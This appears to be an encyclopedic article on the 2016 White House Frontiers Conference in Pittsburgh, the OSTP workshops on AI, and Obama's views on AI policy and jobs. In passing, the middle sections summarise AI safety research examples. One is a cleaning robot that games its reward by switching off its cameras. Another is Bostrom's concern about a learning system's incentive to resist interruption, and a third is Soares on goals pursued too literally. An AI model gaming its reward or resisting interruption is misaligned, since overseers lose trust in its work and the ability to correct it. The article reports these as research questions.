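# The 2016 White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh and Obama-era AI policy

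## How the conference came about

The White House Frontiers Conference was a one-day meeting on science and technology that President Barack Obama hosted in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, on 13 October 2016, with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh as co-hosts. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), it was about how science, technology and innovation could increase prosperity over the next fifty years and beyond. One of its five tracks was on artificial intelligence. The conference matters to the history of AI policy chiefly because the administration published two reports on AI the day before, when Obama had about three months left in office. The reports came out of five months in which federal officials asked researchers, companies and the public what government should do about the technology.

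Two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), did the work. OSTP, which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and technology. The executive branch uses the NSTC to coordinate science policy across federal agencies. John Holdren, OSTP's director in 2016, also managed the NSTC. Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer in OSTP, announced the public consultation on AI and also co-chaired the NSTC's group on the subject.

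They were concerned with what policymakers then called Narrow AI, systems each built for a specific task. Most of the recent progress had come from machine learning, in which software derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main report of 12 October (the AI report), states that the best system's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for people. Machine translation had become usable, though not fluent. But a program that outperformed people at labelling photographs could still classify random noise, with high confidence, as a particular object.

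### Five workshops and a request for comments

On 3 May 2016, OSTP announced that it would co-host a series of public workshops on AI. In the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, Felten promised that the workshops would feed into a public report later that year. The White House also set up an NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which was due to meet for the first time the following week, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016). Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Central Intelligence Agency, and seven White House offices. The subcommittee was to monitor milestones in AI at home and abroad, and to coordinate the government's own use of AI and its research priorities.

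The AI report counts five workshops:

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Future of AI: emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
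| 28 June | Pittsburgh | AI technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts of AI | National Economic Council, New York University |

The original plan was for four workshops, and some documents of the time mention only four. The extra one was in Palo Alto. Stanford University's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* describes a four-hour evening discussion before more than 300 people, part of a Global Entrepreneurship Summit that the US government was holding on the campus. More than 2,000 people attended the five workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

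Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, opened the Seattle meeting by arguing that the government should attend to jobs and privacy first, because there was ample time to deal with machines of human-level generality. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reports that, in answer to a question from the audience, he said people will see more unexpected behaviour from programs they already rely on as software grows more complex. Speakers at the Washington workshop were more optimistic, describing traffic lights that anticipate traffic and game-theoretic patrol schedules for catching poachers, but bias came up there too. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, told Conn that volunteer birdwatchers go only where they expect birds and police patrol only where they expect criminals, so the data from both are skewed before any algorithm is applied to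 them. He added that statisticians can model the skew and correct for it where the data vary enough, but that nothing can be done where the bias is extreme.

The written consultation overlapped with the workshops. The *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was open from 27 June to 22 July and limited each response to 2,000 words. The first four of its eleven topics matched the workshop subjects in the May plan, and the third was safety and control. Others included research gaps, training data, university teaching and the use of prizes to steer development. OSTP received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was one respondent, as its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) records.

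According to the AI report, most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable at that time and wanted agencies to adapt existing rules. The request had invited "the views of the American people", but the 161 letters are weak evidence of public opinion because the commenters were self-selected and many were people or organisations with a stake in the field.

### The safety workshop at Carnegie Mellon

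The Pittsburgh event focused on technical methods that builders of AI systems could use to make sure the systems operated safely and stayed under control. William Scherlis, who directed Carnegie Mellon University's Institute for Software Research, organised it. Its premise, set out in the university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was that the main limit on using AI was now people's confidence in its safety. The organisers wrote that some experts thought the ability to assure safety mattered more to the field's future than better algorithms did.

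Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, describes three versions of the problem. In the first, a self-driving car enters a highway construction zone on a rainy night and has to get its driver's attention and hand over control. This is hard even when the car's software is fixed. If the software keeps learning, its behaviour changes after engineers have checked it. If the car also has to deal with learning systems that other companies have built separately, nobody has checked how the systems behave together. Because the field was immature, Scherlis saw "a window of opportunity" for engineers to make safety part of ordinary practice, and he hoped they could do it "without too much compromise to functionality and learning capability".

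Seventeen experts spoke on 28 June, in four panels that ran from applications and safety requirements, through algorithms and mathematical models, to systems engineering. According to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), four speakers came from government, including John Launchbury of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and Jason Matheny of its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA. Another four came from Microsoft, Google, Uber and the car-parts maker ZF. The other nine were academics, including Dietterich, Claire Tomlin of Berkeley and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon.

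Some of the best-known names had spoken the day before, on 27 June, at a technical meeting the university held to prepare for the public one. The technical meeting had an open call for white papers, and Felten and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped introduce it. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, shared a session with two Carnegie Mellon computer scientists, Andrew Moore and Tom Mitchell. Mallah was the only speaker on either day from such an organisation. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google Brain and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in the last session.

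Amodei was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper that several speakers mentioned. It uses a cleaning robot as its running example of how a machine might go wrong without anyone intending harm. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras. Checking some of its duties, such as leaving people's belongings alone, takes too much effort to do often, so the robot has to behave well with little supervision. It should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping strategies. Habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office. The AI report quotes the paper's whole list. It also places Amodei at the public workshop, whereas Carnegie Mellon University's programme lists him only on the 27th. The NSTC seems to have treated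 the two days as one event.

Moore, the dean of computer science, made the most practical proposal recorded in the AI report. He argued that because nobody could see clearly into the algorithms, the best protection was to write a long list of bad outcomes and build a specialised test to rule out each one. The report's example is a photo-captioning program that scored well on photographs overall but had put the word "gorilla" on pictures of some dark-skinned people. A test of how the program labelled human faces could have caught that. The case also shows the method's weakness, which is that somebody has to think of the bad outcome first. Other speakers pointed to the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants, who already knew how to argue for the safety of a design and explain its risks. The workshop's common theme was that AI developers should learn from them.

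### A conference in Pittsburgh

The May plan did not mention a conference with the president. Obama was to guest-edit the November issue of *Wired* on the theme of "Frontiers", and Henry (2016) wrote in a science policy bulletin of the American Institute of Physics that the issue had inspired the conference. The University of Pittsburgh's *President Obama to Host White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh* announced the event on 30 August and included AI in one of its five "frontiers". On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) published the 161 responses to the AI consultation for OSTP and announced in the same post that the next White House event on AI would take place at the conference.

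Cristin Dorgelo, OSTP's chief of staff, told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that choosing the city was "simple" and called it a "natural home" for such a discussion. The city was a good choice. Carnegie Mellon had run the safety workshop in June, and Obama had visited its National Robotics Engineering Center in 2011. The University of Pittsburgh ranked fifth in the country for grants from the National Institutes of Health, which was relevant because the conference also covered medicine.

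More than 700 people took part, according to THE Journal's *President Obama Pushes Innovation ‘Frontiers’ in STEM*, and the organisers streamed every session online. The five tracks, as the White House (2016) described them a week beforehand, were these:

- Personal Frontiers: health care and precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient
- Local Frontiers: technology and data in cities, including transport and criminal justice
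- National Frontiers: AI, data science, machine learning, automation and robotics
- Global Frontiers: clean energy and climate information
- Interplanetary Frontiers: space exploration and the journey to Mars

The National Frontiers track had speakers from large technology companies, universities and DARPA. Obama's panel was part of Personal Frontiers instead, where he discussed the future of medicine with the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande. The rest of the plenary programme covered economic mobility, climate and access to space. The day ended with stargazing at the university's Allegheny Observatory.

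The administration opened the conference with what it called more than $300 million in announcements. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists $70 million for brain research at the National Institutes of Health, $16 million for the Precision Medicine Initiative, $165 million for cities and $50 million for small satellites, a total of $301 million. CIO's *White House releases money for small-satellite broadband, smart cities* reported that $100 million of the money for cities was private, so the government's share of the total was about $200 million.

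None of the four sums was for AI research. The Benton Foundation's *Harnessing the Possibilities of Science, Technology, and Innovation*, which summarises the White House fact sheet, lists the release of the AI report under AI, with no amount. However, the American Geosciences Institute (2016) included AI among the fields that the new funding would help to cover, and CDRinfo's *New U.S. Federal Investments Cover Technology Initiatives* (2016) put AI in the headline, though its article also lists only the report under AI. Most likely, both confused the funding with the AI report because they appeared on the same list.

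A little of the money may also have gone to AI indirectly. Pittsburgh's share of the transport grants was nearly $11 million, part of it for smart traffic signals along the city's main roads. Stephen Smith, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, had presented similar signals at the Washington workshop in June as an example of AI for social good.

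## The AI sessions at Carnegie Mellon

The National Frontiers track ran from 8:30 to noon in Carnegie Mellon's Cohon University Center, where Obama spoke later that day. The White House had said the track would cover how companies and leading thinkers were working to "responsibly harness the potential" of AI for all Americans. The full programme, printed before the event in the University of Pittsburgh's student newspaper, The Pitt News, listed twenty people across a governor's welcome, seven short talks under the title "AI for Good" and two panels.

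There is little record of what they said. The White House (2016) published transcripts of Obama's panel and speech, but there seems to be no transcript of the AI track. Carnegie Mellon University's *Media Kit for The White House Frontiers Conference* lists a video of the track, but no working copy has turned up. An official video, the White House's *White House Frontiers Conference* (2016), lasts 74 minutes, too short to cover the whole morning. The other sources are a few press reports and some articles that universities wrote about their own people. Together they confirm by name that ten of the twenty spoke.

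Tom Wolf, the governor of Pennsylvania, is one of the ten. A copy of the schedule kept by CASE, an association for university fundraisers and communications staff, lists his subject as how state and local government could use new technology. In the part that the University of Pittsburgh recorded, Wolf expressed civic pride, asking what document could have been more innovative in its time than one declaring that all men are created equal, and describing Pennsylvania as old and modest but innovative.

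### Seven talks on "AI for Good"

Tanya Berger-Wolf, Stephen Smith and Suchi Saria gave talks before the industry panel, and four more talks followed it. Wright (2016) noted in *The White House Frontiers Conference*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, that all three had appeared at the Washington workshop in June. No later report names them, but the University of Pittsburgh's article on the morning mentions all three of their subjects.

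Berger-Wolf, a computer science professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago, spoke about wildlife. Her project, Wildbook, recognises individual animals in photographs by their markings, so it counts a zebra photographed twice only once. In January 2016 it produced a census of the endangered Grevy's zebra from pictures ordinary people had taken in Kenya. According to a seminar notice from DIMACS, a mathematics and computing centre at Rutgers University, this was the first full census of a species from such photographs, and the Red List of threatened species uses its numbers.

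Smith, a research professor at Carnegie Mellon, spoke about Pittsburgh's traffic. Ordinary signals follow timing plans set in advance by engineers and work poorly when traffic departs from the usual pattern. Smith's system, Surtrac, treats each junction as a scheduling problem. Sensors detect approaching vehicles, and software groups them into clusters, such as a queue at a red light or a group arriving together. The software then finds the order for letting the clusters through that minimises their total delay, and changes the lights to match. Each junction also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic it is about to release towards them, which they use in their own schedules. The calculation repeats as often as once a second. Because no central computer runs the network, a city can add junctions a few at a time.

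*Smart Urban Signal Networks* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. The researchers timed drives through the area under the old signals and again under the new ones. On average, travel time fell by about 25 per cent, waiting time by about 40 per cent and estimated emissions by about 21 per cent. These gains are large, but the test was small and run by the system's own designers. Surtrac's core method comes from planning and scheduling, not machine learning. In planning and scheduling, an older branch of AI, software searches for a good sequence of actions.

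Saria, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, spoke on health care. The example in the University of Pittsburgh's article is sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly but is treatable if caught in time. Saria's group had written software that searches the data hospitals already collect for patients at risk.

Robin Murphy, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, opened the second set of talks with drones for search and rescue. According to Pittsburgh Magazine's *5 Things I Learned About AI at President Obama's Frontiers Conference*, whose reporter listened to the track, AI had helped in 26 disasters since the attacks of 11 September 2001. That figure is hard to reconcile with the one Murphy gave a United Nations conference the year before. The Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Murphy invited speaker at UN conference in Japan* (2015) reports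 that she counted 43 disasters between 2001 and 2014 in which people used ground, air or marine robots. The 26 may be the tally for her own centre, which had taken part in 17 of the 43.

Disaster robots are also not necessarily intelligent, since a person often steers them by remote control. Murphy had just won a grant to work on this limitation. Texas A&M Engineering's *Murphy presents at White House Frontiers Conference, receives new robotics grant* (2016) describes a three-year project on a second robot that would position itself, without instructions, to give the first robot's operator a better view. Few researchers had explored whether operators would trust such an assistant.

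Stefano Ermon, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University, spoke on mapping poverty from satellite images. A program that learns to recognise poverty needs examples of places whose wealth is already known from household surveys. Many African countries had seldom carried out such surveys. Ermon and his colleagues found a way around this shortage of data in *Combining Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Predict Poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016), published two months before the conference.

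The researchers started with a neural network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs. They then trained it to predict, from a daytime satellite image, how bright the same place is at night. Night-time brightness is a rough sign of wealth, and satellites record it for the whole world, so there were plenty of training examples. The network had to learn which landscape features go with bright lights, without being given a list of them. Pittsburgh Magazine's account of the talk mentions roads, waterways, bridges and urban hubs. Finally, the researchers used the much smaller set of surveys to relate those features to what households spent and owned.

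They checked the predictions against survey results they had held back. The method explained 37 to 55 per cent of the variation in average household spending between places in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi. For household assets, with Rwanda added, it explained 55 to 75 per cent. It also distinguished poor places from very poor ones better than night lights alone, because both are mostly dark at night. A map like this could help an aid agency choose between districts, but it could not identify the poor households within a village.

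Michael Walker, a programme manager at DARPA, presented the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which computers had to defend software without human help. Seven machines had competed in the final in Las Vegas that August. Each had to find flaws in programs it had not seen before, repair its own copies and attack its rivals'. Defenders are normally at a disadvantage because they have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Walker described automation as "erasing structural disadvantage of network defense". Pittsburgh Magazine wrote that a problem remained, because people also write the defending machines' code and make mistakes in it.

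Michael Boninger, a professor of physical medicine and rehabilitation at the University of Pittsburgh, gave the last talk, on brain-computer interfaces. In the Pittsburgh system, electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement pick up electrical activity when a paralysed person thinks about moving an arm, and a computer translates that activity into movements of a robotic arm. Vitone, writing in the university's medical magazine, describes a video Boninger showed of a paralysed young father grasping his girlfriend's hand for the first time in years, although he could not feel her hand.

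The Pittsburgh team and colleagues at the University of Chicago also implanted electrodes in the sensory cortex, the part of the brain that registers touch, to restore feeling. Stimulating it makes the patient feel pressure in the robotic fingers. Nathan Copeland, who had been paralysed since a car accident, became the first person to feel touch through a brain-controlled artificial limb. He met Obama at the University of Pittsburgh that afternoon, where they shook hands and bumped fists. Pittsburgh Magazine reports that the fist bump happened in front of the audience at Carnegie Mellon, but Vitone quotes Obama recalling it to that audience.

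The seven systems were at different stages. Surtrac was already directing traffic on public roads, while only a few volunteers had ever used the brain interface. Hardly anyone would object to the aims of all seven, which left the harder questions to the panels.

### The industry panel

Issie Lapowsky, a staff writer at *Wired*, was the moderator of "Best Practices in AI". There were five panellists:

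- Jeannette Wing, corporate vice president at Microsoft Research
- Françoise Beaufays, research scientist at Google
- Yann LeCun, director of AI research at Facebook
- Guruduth Banavar, vice president of cognitive computing at IBM Research
- Raffi Krikorian, engineering lead at Uber's Advanced Technologies Center

Two of them had local ties. Wing was also a consulting professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to the university's *CMU, Pitt To Host Obama, White House Frontiers Conference* (2016), and Uber was testing self-driving cars on Pittsburgh's streets.

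The discussion lasted a little under an hour, but only a few sentences of it survive. They come from Wall Street Daily's *White House Prepares for Rise of the Machines* (2016), an investors' newsletter column that mocks Obama throughout. The quotations are probably accurate, since the column tells readers where the panel begins in the recording, but a hostile writer chose them.

LeCun spoke about common sense. Most of the successful systems of 2016 learned from examples that people had labelled, such as thousands of photographs marked "cat", whereas a small child learns without labels that dropped objects fall. LeCun told the audience that researchers did not know how to make machines learn like this, by observing the world. He compared the problem to a mountain and said they could not tell "how many mountains are behind it". He had raised the subject at the New York workshop in July. According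 to Fast Forward Labs' *What We Liked at AINow* (2016), he described unsupervised learning there, in which software finds structure in unlabelled data, as the next step.

That prediction has come true for text, because today's language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in unlabelled writing. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun admits he was surprised by how well this works. He maintains that learning from video is still much harder and that current systems are far behind animals in understanding the physical world, though he now chairs a company built on a rival approach and so has a stake in this view.

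Banavar argued that where people and machines work together, "there's got to be an element of trust", and that building it would take time. The organisers of the June safety workshop had started from a similra premise, but they wanted to earn trust through engineering that could show a system to be safe. Companies can also win trust by advertising, and the surviving quotation does not show how Banavar thought it should be earned.

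Krikorian's remarks at the conference are lost. At a separate event in Pittsburgh, he told an audience of about thirty that automation "takes away jobs from other people". BuzzFeed reports that he called this an ethical question he struggled with. Uber's drivers were the obvious example of people who could lose their jobs to automation.

Four of the five companies on the panel had helped found the Partnership on AI only weeks before, in September 2016. The Partnership, whose full name was the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, began as an industry body for developing and sharing good practice. Its founders were Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. All of these companies except Amazon were represented on the panel, along with Uber, which was not a founder.

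There is no evidence for Wall Street Daily's claim that the panel was the Partnership's own attempt to calm public fears. The White House organised the conference, and the programme lists the speakers under their employers' names. Still, the panel was about how AI companies ought to behave, and all its members came from AI companies, most of which had just set up the Partnership to work out the standards among themselves. The Partnership's link with the White House soon became closer. Terah Lyons, who with Felten had published the responses to OSTP's consultation, was the Partnership's executive director by April 2018, when she described it to a House subcommittee as "unique and unprecedented" in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018).

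### The panel on the challenges of AI

The last session was the closest the track came to a discussion of policy, but even less record of it survives. The schedule that CASE keeps omits it. Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, was to moderate, according to the University of Washington's *UW law professor Ryan Calo to join experts at White House conference* (2016), published the day before. The panellists on the programme were Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon; Fei-Fei Li, a computer science professor at Stanford; Andrew McAfee, co-director of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy; and two legal scholars, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. Reporters quoted Li, Moore and McAfee afterwards, but the only record of McDonough, Mulligan and Calo's part in the session is the advance notice.

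IEEE Spectrum's *Computer Vision Leader Fei-Fei Li on Why AI Needs Diversity* quotes Li telling the audience that everything before the 2010s was "AI in-vitro" and that the technology was now going in vivo, into every part of industry and personal life. She borrowed the terms from biology, where in vitro experiments take place in a dish and in vivo experiments in a living body. She also warned that too few Americans were studying computer science. Moore joked that in 2036 the country would see its last president who was not a computer scientist.

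McAfee said the best solutions would always come from "minds and machines working together". BINUS University's *What AI Experts Say Smart Machines Will Do to Human Jobs*, an article on the conference, describes the speakers as confident that people would adapt. McAfee was less reassuring elsewhere. He had testified on the subject to a congressional committee that year (U.S. Congress, 2016). MIT IDE's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017) summarises a talk from a few months after the conference, in which he explained that the automation of routine work had been hollowing out mid-level jobs for forty years. Both views can be true, because a firm may get its best results from people and machines together and still need fewer people.

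Calo was due to discuss how regulation could help make AI safe. His published comments from that year favour a light touch. At the Seattle workshop in May, which he helped organise, he told MIT Technology Review (*What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party*, 2016) that the idea was not for government to regulate AI but to use its "many other levers", such as procurement and coordination between agencies. Procurement can be a strong lever because a government can set conditions for the systems it buys without passing a law.

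Calo worried about the loss of recourse. His example, in Stanford CIS's *White House, University of Washington Co-host Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, is a traveller whom software has put on a no-fly list. The software calculates a likelihood from a great deal of information, and the traveller has no file to inspect and dispute. Few legislators had thought about such cases. In a later law review article, Calo wrote that his search had found no congressional hearing on AI before 2016. He added that in 1960 people had urged John F. Kennedy to hold a conference on robots and labour, but Kennedy declined.

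Mulligan's slides for a National Academies meeting in December 2016 give the clearest account of her position at the time. The title of Mulligan (2016), *Handoffs with Integrity*, refers to handing a task from people to a machine. The machine may do the task well and still damage values that the older arrangement protected, and she listed privacy, autonomy, fairness and responsibility. Mass data collection can harm privacy, and so can inference, because software can work out facts that a person never disclosed. She traced bias to several sources, including the designers' own values and, as Dietterich had in June, the way the data were gathered. According to the agenda in the National Academies' *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Calo chaired the meeting's planning committee and Banavar spoke at the meeting.

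The speakers came from a fairly small circle. Apart from Wolf, McDonough and Lapowsky, the programme had seventeen experts: eleven from universities, five from companies and one from DARPA. At least seven had taken part in the summer's workshops, including Li, who co-hosted the one at Stanford, according to Stanford News (2016). Nobody on the programme came from a trade union or a civil rights group, although jobs and bias had been leading subjects all summer.

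Nobody came from an organisation concerned with the long-term risks of advanced AI either, and none of the seventeen mainly researched that subject. The June meetings at the same university had at least included Mallah and Amodei. Calo was the only panellist connected with safety in the advance notices, and he had said in May that he saw no evidence of machines harbouring ill will towards people. That is a better response to the fear of malicious machines in films than to Amodei's paper, which does not depend on ill will.

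Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who had not spoken that morning, gave the National Frontiers talk in the afternoon plenary session. In the prepared text, which O'Reilly Media published, he describes asking a $200 device in his kitchen to call him a car to the airport, and compares new technology to the first controlled fire, which may have alarmed the people around it, "but they were warmed by it".

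## What Obama said about AI in Wired and in Pittsburgh

Obama's own views on AI are much better documented than the morning's sessions, but most of the record comes from *Wired*. On 30 August 2016, the day the University of Pittsburgh announced the conference, the magazine announced that he would guest-edit its November issue. CNNMoney (2016) reported the magazine's claim that no sitting president had edited a magazine before. Less than two weeks earlier, according to The Washington Times (2016), *Wired* had made its first presidential endorsement, for Hillary Clinton.

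Scott Dadich, *Wired*'s editor-in-chief, insisted that the issue was not about politics. In his account, quoted in Physics Today's *Obama science legacy draws media attention* (2016), an Obama adviser approached him about working together, and he proposed the guest editorship because he wanted something more ambitious than an interview. The White House supplied pages of ideas and helped choose the stories, and *Wired*'s staff reported and wrote them.

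Dadich told readers, in a passage reprinted by VOA News, that the issue had sections on personal, local, national and international frontiers, and a final one inspired by *Star Trek*. The conference had the same five divisions under slightly different names, but their contents did not always match. In August, *Wired* planned to put civil rights and medical data under national frontiers, while the national division in Pittsburgh covered AI and robotics.

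Obama's own essay for the issue, "Now Is the Greatest Time to Be Alive", is mainly a case for optimism about science. He mentions AI at the start as one of the subjects that tempted him to guest-edit the issue. He wrote that his favourite film of the previous year, *The Martian*, showed how people could solve almost any problem through ingenuity, respect for facts and faith in each other. Philanthropy Daily's *What will the forty-fourth president do after leaving the White House?* lists low rates of crime, teenage pregnancy and poverty among his evidence of progress. He wanted the country to fund science and to celebrate the winners of science fairs as it does the winners of the Super Bowl. But past progress is weak evidence about a new technology, and in his interview for the same issue Obama doubted that history was a safe guide to how AI would affect jobs.

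### The interview with Joi Ito

Obama chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT News. Dadich moderated the conversation at the White House, and *Wired* published it online on 12 October, the day the AI report came out.

Obama distinguished specialised AI, which the AI report calls Narrow AI, from general AI. Crosbie quotes him as saying that general AI was still a "reasonably long way away". In long extracts reprinted in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he said it was still worth thinking about because it raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialised systems. Specialised systems were already used in medicine, transport and electricity supply, and most of what he said about policy concerned them.

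Obama thought the government's role in regulating AI should grow with the technology. Early on, he said, "a thousand flowers should bloom", and the government should invest heavily in research and regulate lightly. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours light regulation, quoted that line with approval. Later, the government would have to work out how the technology fitted into existing rules and make sure those rules reflected widely shared values, or some groups might lose out. This approach keeps officials from writing rules for systems nobody understands yet, but by the time a technology is mature, companies have built businesses on it and will resist changes. Obama did not say how to tell when the early period was over.

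Obama took his example of a choice about values from Ito. A self-driving car might be able to avoid a pedestrian only by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. A human driver would react in the moment, but the car's makers have to decide beforehand what it will do, and Obama asked who would set those rules. Ito worried about the people who were setting them by default. He described the people building AI as mostly white and male, and more comfortable with computers than with people. He said many of them felt that general AI would save them from having to worry about "messy stuff like politics and society".

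Obama argued that the government had to help pay for AI if Americans wanted it to reflect the values of a diverse community. The space programme had once cost half a per cent of national output, which he put at $80 billion a year in today's terms, while the government was probably spending less than $1 billion on AI. He also complained that society's commitment to basic research had weakened, and Ito added that most of the billion-dollar laboratories now belonged to businesses. But funding gives a government much more influence over what researchers study than over how a company programs its cars. Influencing the cars requires regulation, which Obama wanted to keep light for the time being.

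Obama had told his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over the world and more about hostile states and groups breaking into computer systems. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) quotes him adding that the weaknesses of existing systems would become a problem "pretty quick". He saw this as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity, with better-equipped attackers. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), he said that international norms for AI, and ways of verifying that countries kept to them, were at an early stage. One difficulty was that the line between attack and defence was blurred, as DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge had shown that August.

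Obama had been talking about automation and pay since at least June. BIEN (2016), a network that promotes discussion of basic income, quoted him telling *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the country would have to re-examine its "social compact", by which he meant arrangements such as the 40-hour week and the minimum wage, as it had during and after the Great Depression. BIEN notes that Obama himself turned the *Wired* interview to the economy, remarking that most people were worried about their jobs and not about the singularity, the point at which machines quickly surpass human intelligence.

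Obama said he leaned towards optimism, since earlier technologies had created new jobs and raised living standards. He was less sure about AI because it could be applied to so many kinds of work at once. He said highly skilled people would use it to do more and sell more, while people in low-skilled jobs would become redundant or keep their jobs at lower wages. As society grew richer, the link between "how much you work and how much you make" would weaken, according to Business Insider's quotation of him. The country would then have to decide more deliberately which work it valued. CNNMoney's *Obama warns of the danger of AI wiping out jobs* reports that he gave teachers as an example of underpaid workers.

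The example also leaves much open, since replacing drivers with software would not raise teachers' pay unless somebody voted to spend the money. Obama wanted a debate on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but took no side. Jezebel's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* found him less cautious than the AI report on the economy, but still very general.

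### Would people see general AI coming?

Obama did not dismiss the risk from superintelligent machines. MIRI quotes him as saying it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that could show general intelligence developing. He reasoned that if people could see it coming over "three decades, five decades", then "our kids, or our grandkids" would notice and work out what to do.

The argument depends on human-level AI being a long way off, and many researchers did not expect that. In a survey that the AI report cites, half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That was 24 years away, less than the shortest period Obama mentioned, and the 50 per cent chance includes some chance of a much earlier date.

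It also needs signs that people can recognise. When officials asked researchers at the summer's workshops which milestones to look for, some suggested a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot able to do all the housework. Others suggested one method replacing several, or progress on particular problems such as transfer learning, in which software applies what it has learned from one task to another. If systems become more general gradually, there may be no obvious moment to issue a warning.

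Several people had told OSTP that summer that AI safety research should start at once. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened, which would be the wrong way to approach a superintelligent machine. He wanted them to start on a theory that could predict a machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, thought public funding could help researchers deal with the problem early instead of reacting to serious failures. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had popularised the subject, listed four topics ready for research, including how to remove a learning system's incentive to resist being interrupted.

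Finally, people who see the signs must be willing to act on them. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, warned of races between developers, since a developer who fears falling behind has a reason to keep going. He recommended incentives for them to cooperate, but he too advised against broad regulation. In 2016, Obama and the people most worried about superintelligence agreed on light regulation but disagreed about how soon the research was needed.

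Obama had plenty of support. The Association for the Advancement of AI told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, although it also called for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. Sven Koenig, writing for a group of AI specialists in the Association for Computing Machinery, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. But Soares worried in his letter that a system might pursue its programmed goal all too well when the goal was not quite what people had intended, which does not require the machine to be conscious.

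Obama was right that people would see something coming, but his timetable was too long, since those people were his contemporaries rather than their grandchildren. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026, less than ten years after the interview. Dario Amodei, who had spoken at Carnegie Mellon's technical meeting in June 2016, made the first call.

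### The speech and the panel

In *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University*, Obama (2016) mentioned AI only twice, both times in passing. He called Pittsburgh the birthplace of some of the world's most advanced AI and robotics, and he told the audience that they were harnessing AI "for the good of all of us". Most of the speech celebrated American innovation, including Pittsburgh's revival, and his administration's record on science. He also attacked politicians who denied climate change or tried to cut research budgets, saying that when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Americans did not deny that it was up there. He ended by talking about Nathan Copeland's brain implant.

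The panel that followed was about brain science and medical data. Atul Gawande moderated it, and the other speakers were Kafui Dzirasa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at Duke University; Riccardo Sabatini, a physicist who applied machine learning to genomes at the company Human Longevity; and Zoë Keating, a cellist who had become a patient advocate after her husband's cancer. Keating imagined an AI that would pick out what a doctor needed to know from a patient's records, with a person still there to guide the patient (White House, 2016).

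Obama wanted patients to own their medical data and researchers to pool it, so that a scientist studying one cancer could use data from as many as a million people. Gawande objected that hackers had already stolen his government background records and might steal his genome next. Obama replied that a fragmented health system was just as easy to hack as a well-integrated one, so fear of hacking should not stop the improvements. This reply is incomplete, because a single large database gives a thief much more at once. Sabatini then said that his group's software could go a long way towards identifying people from their genes alone, which makes the problem harder.

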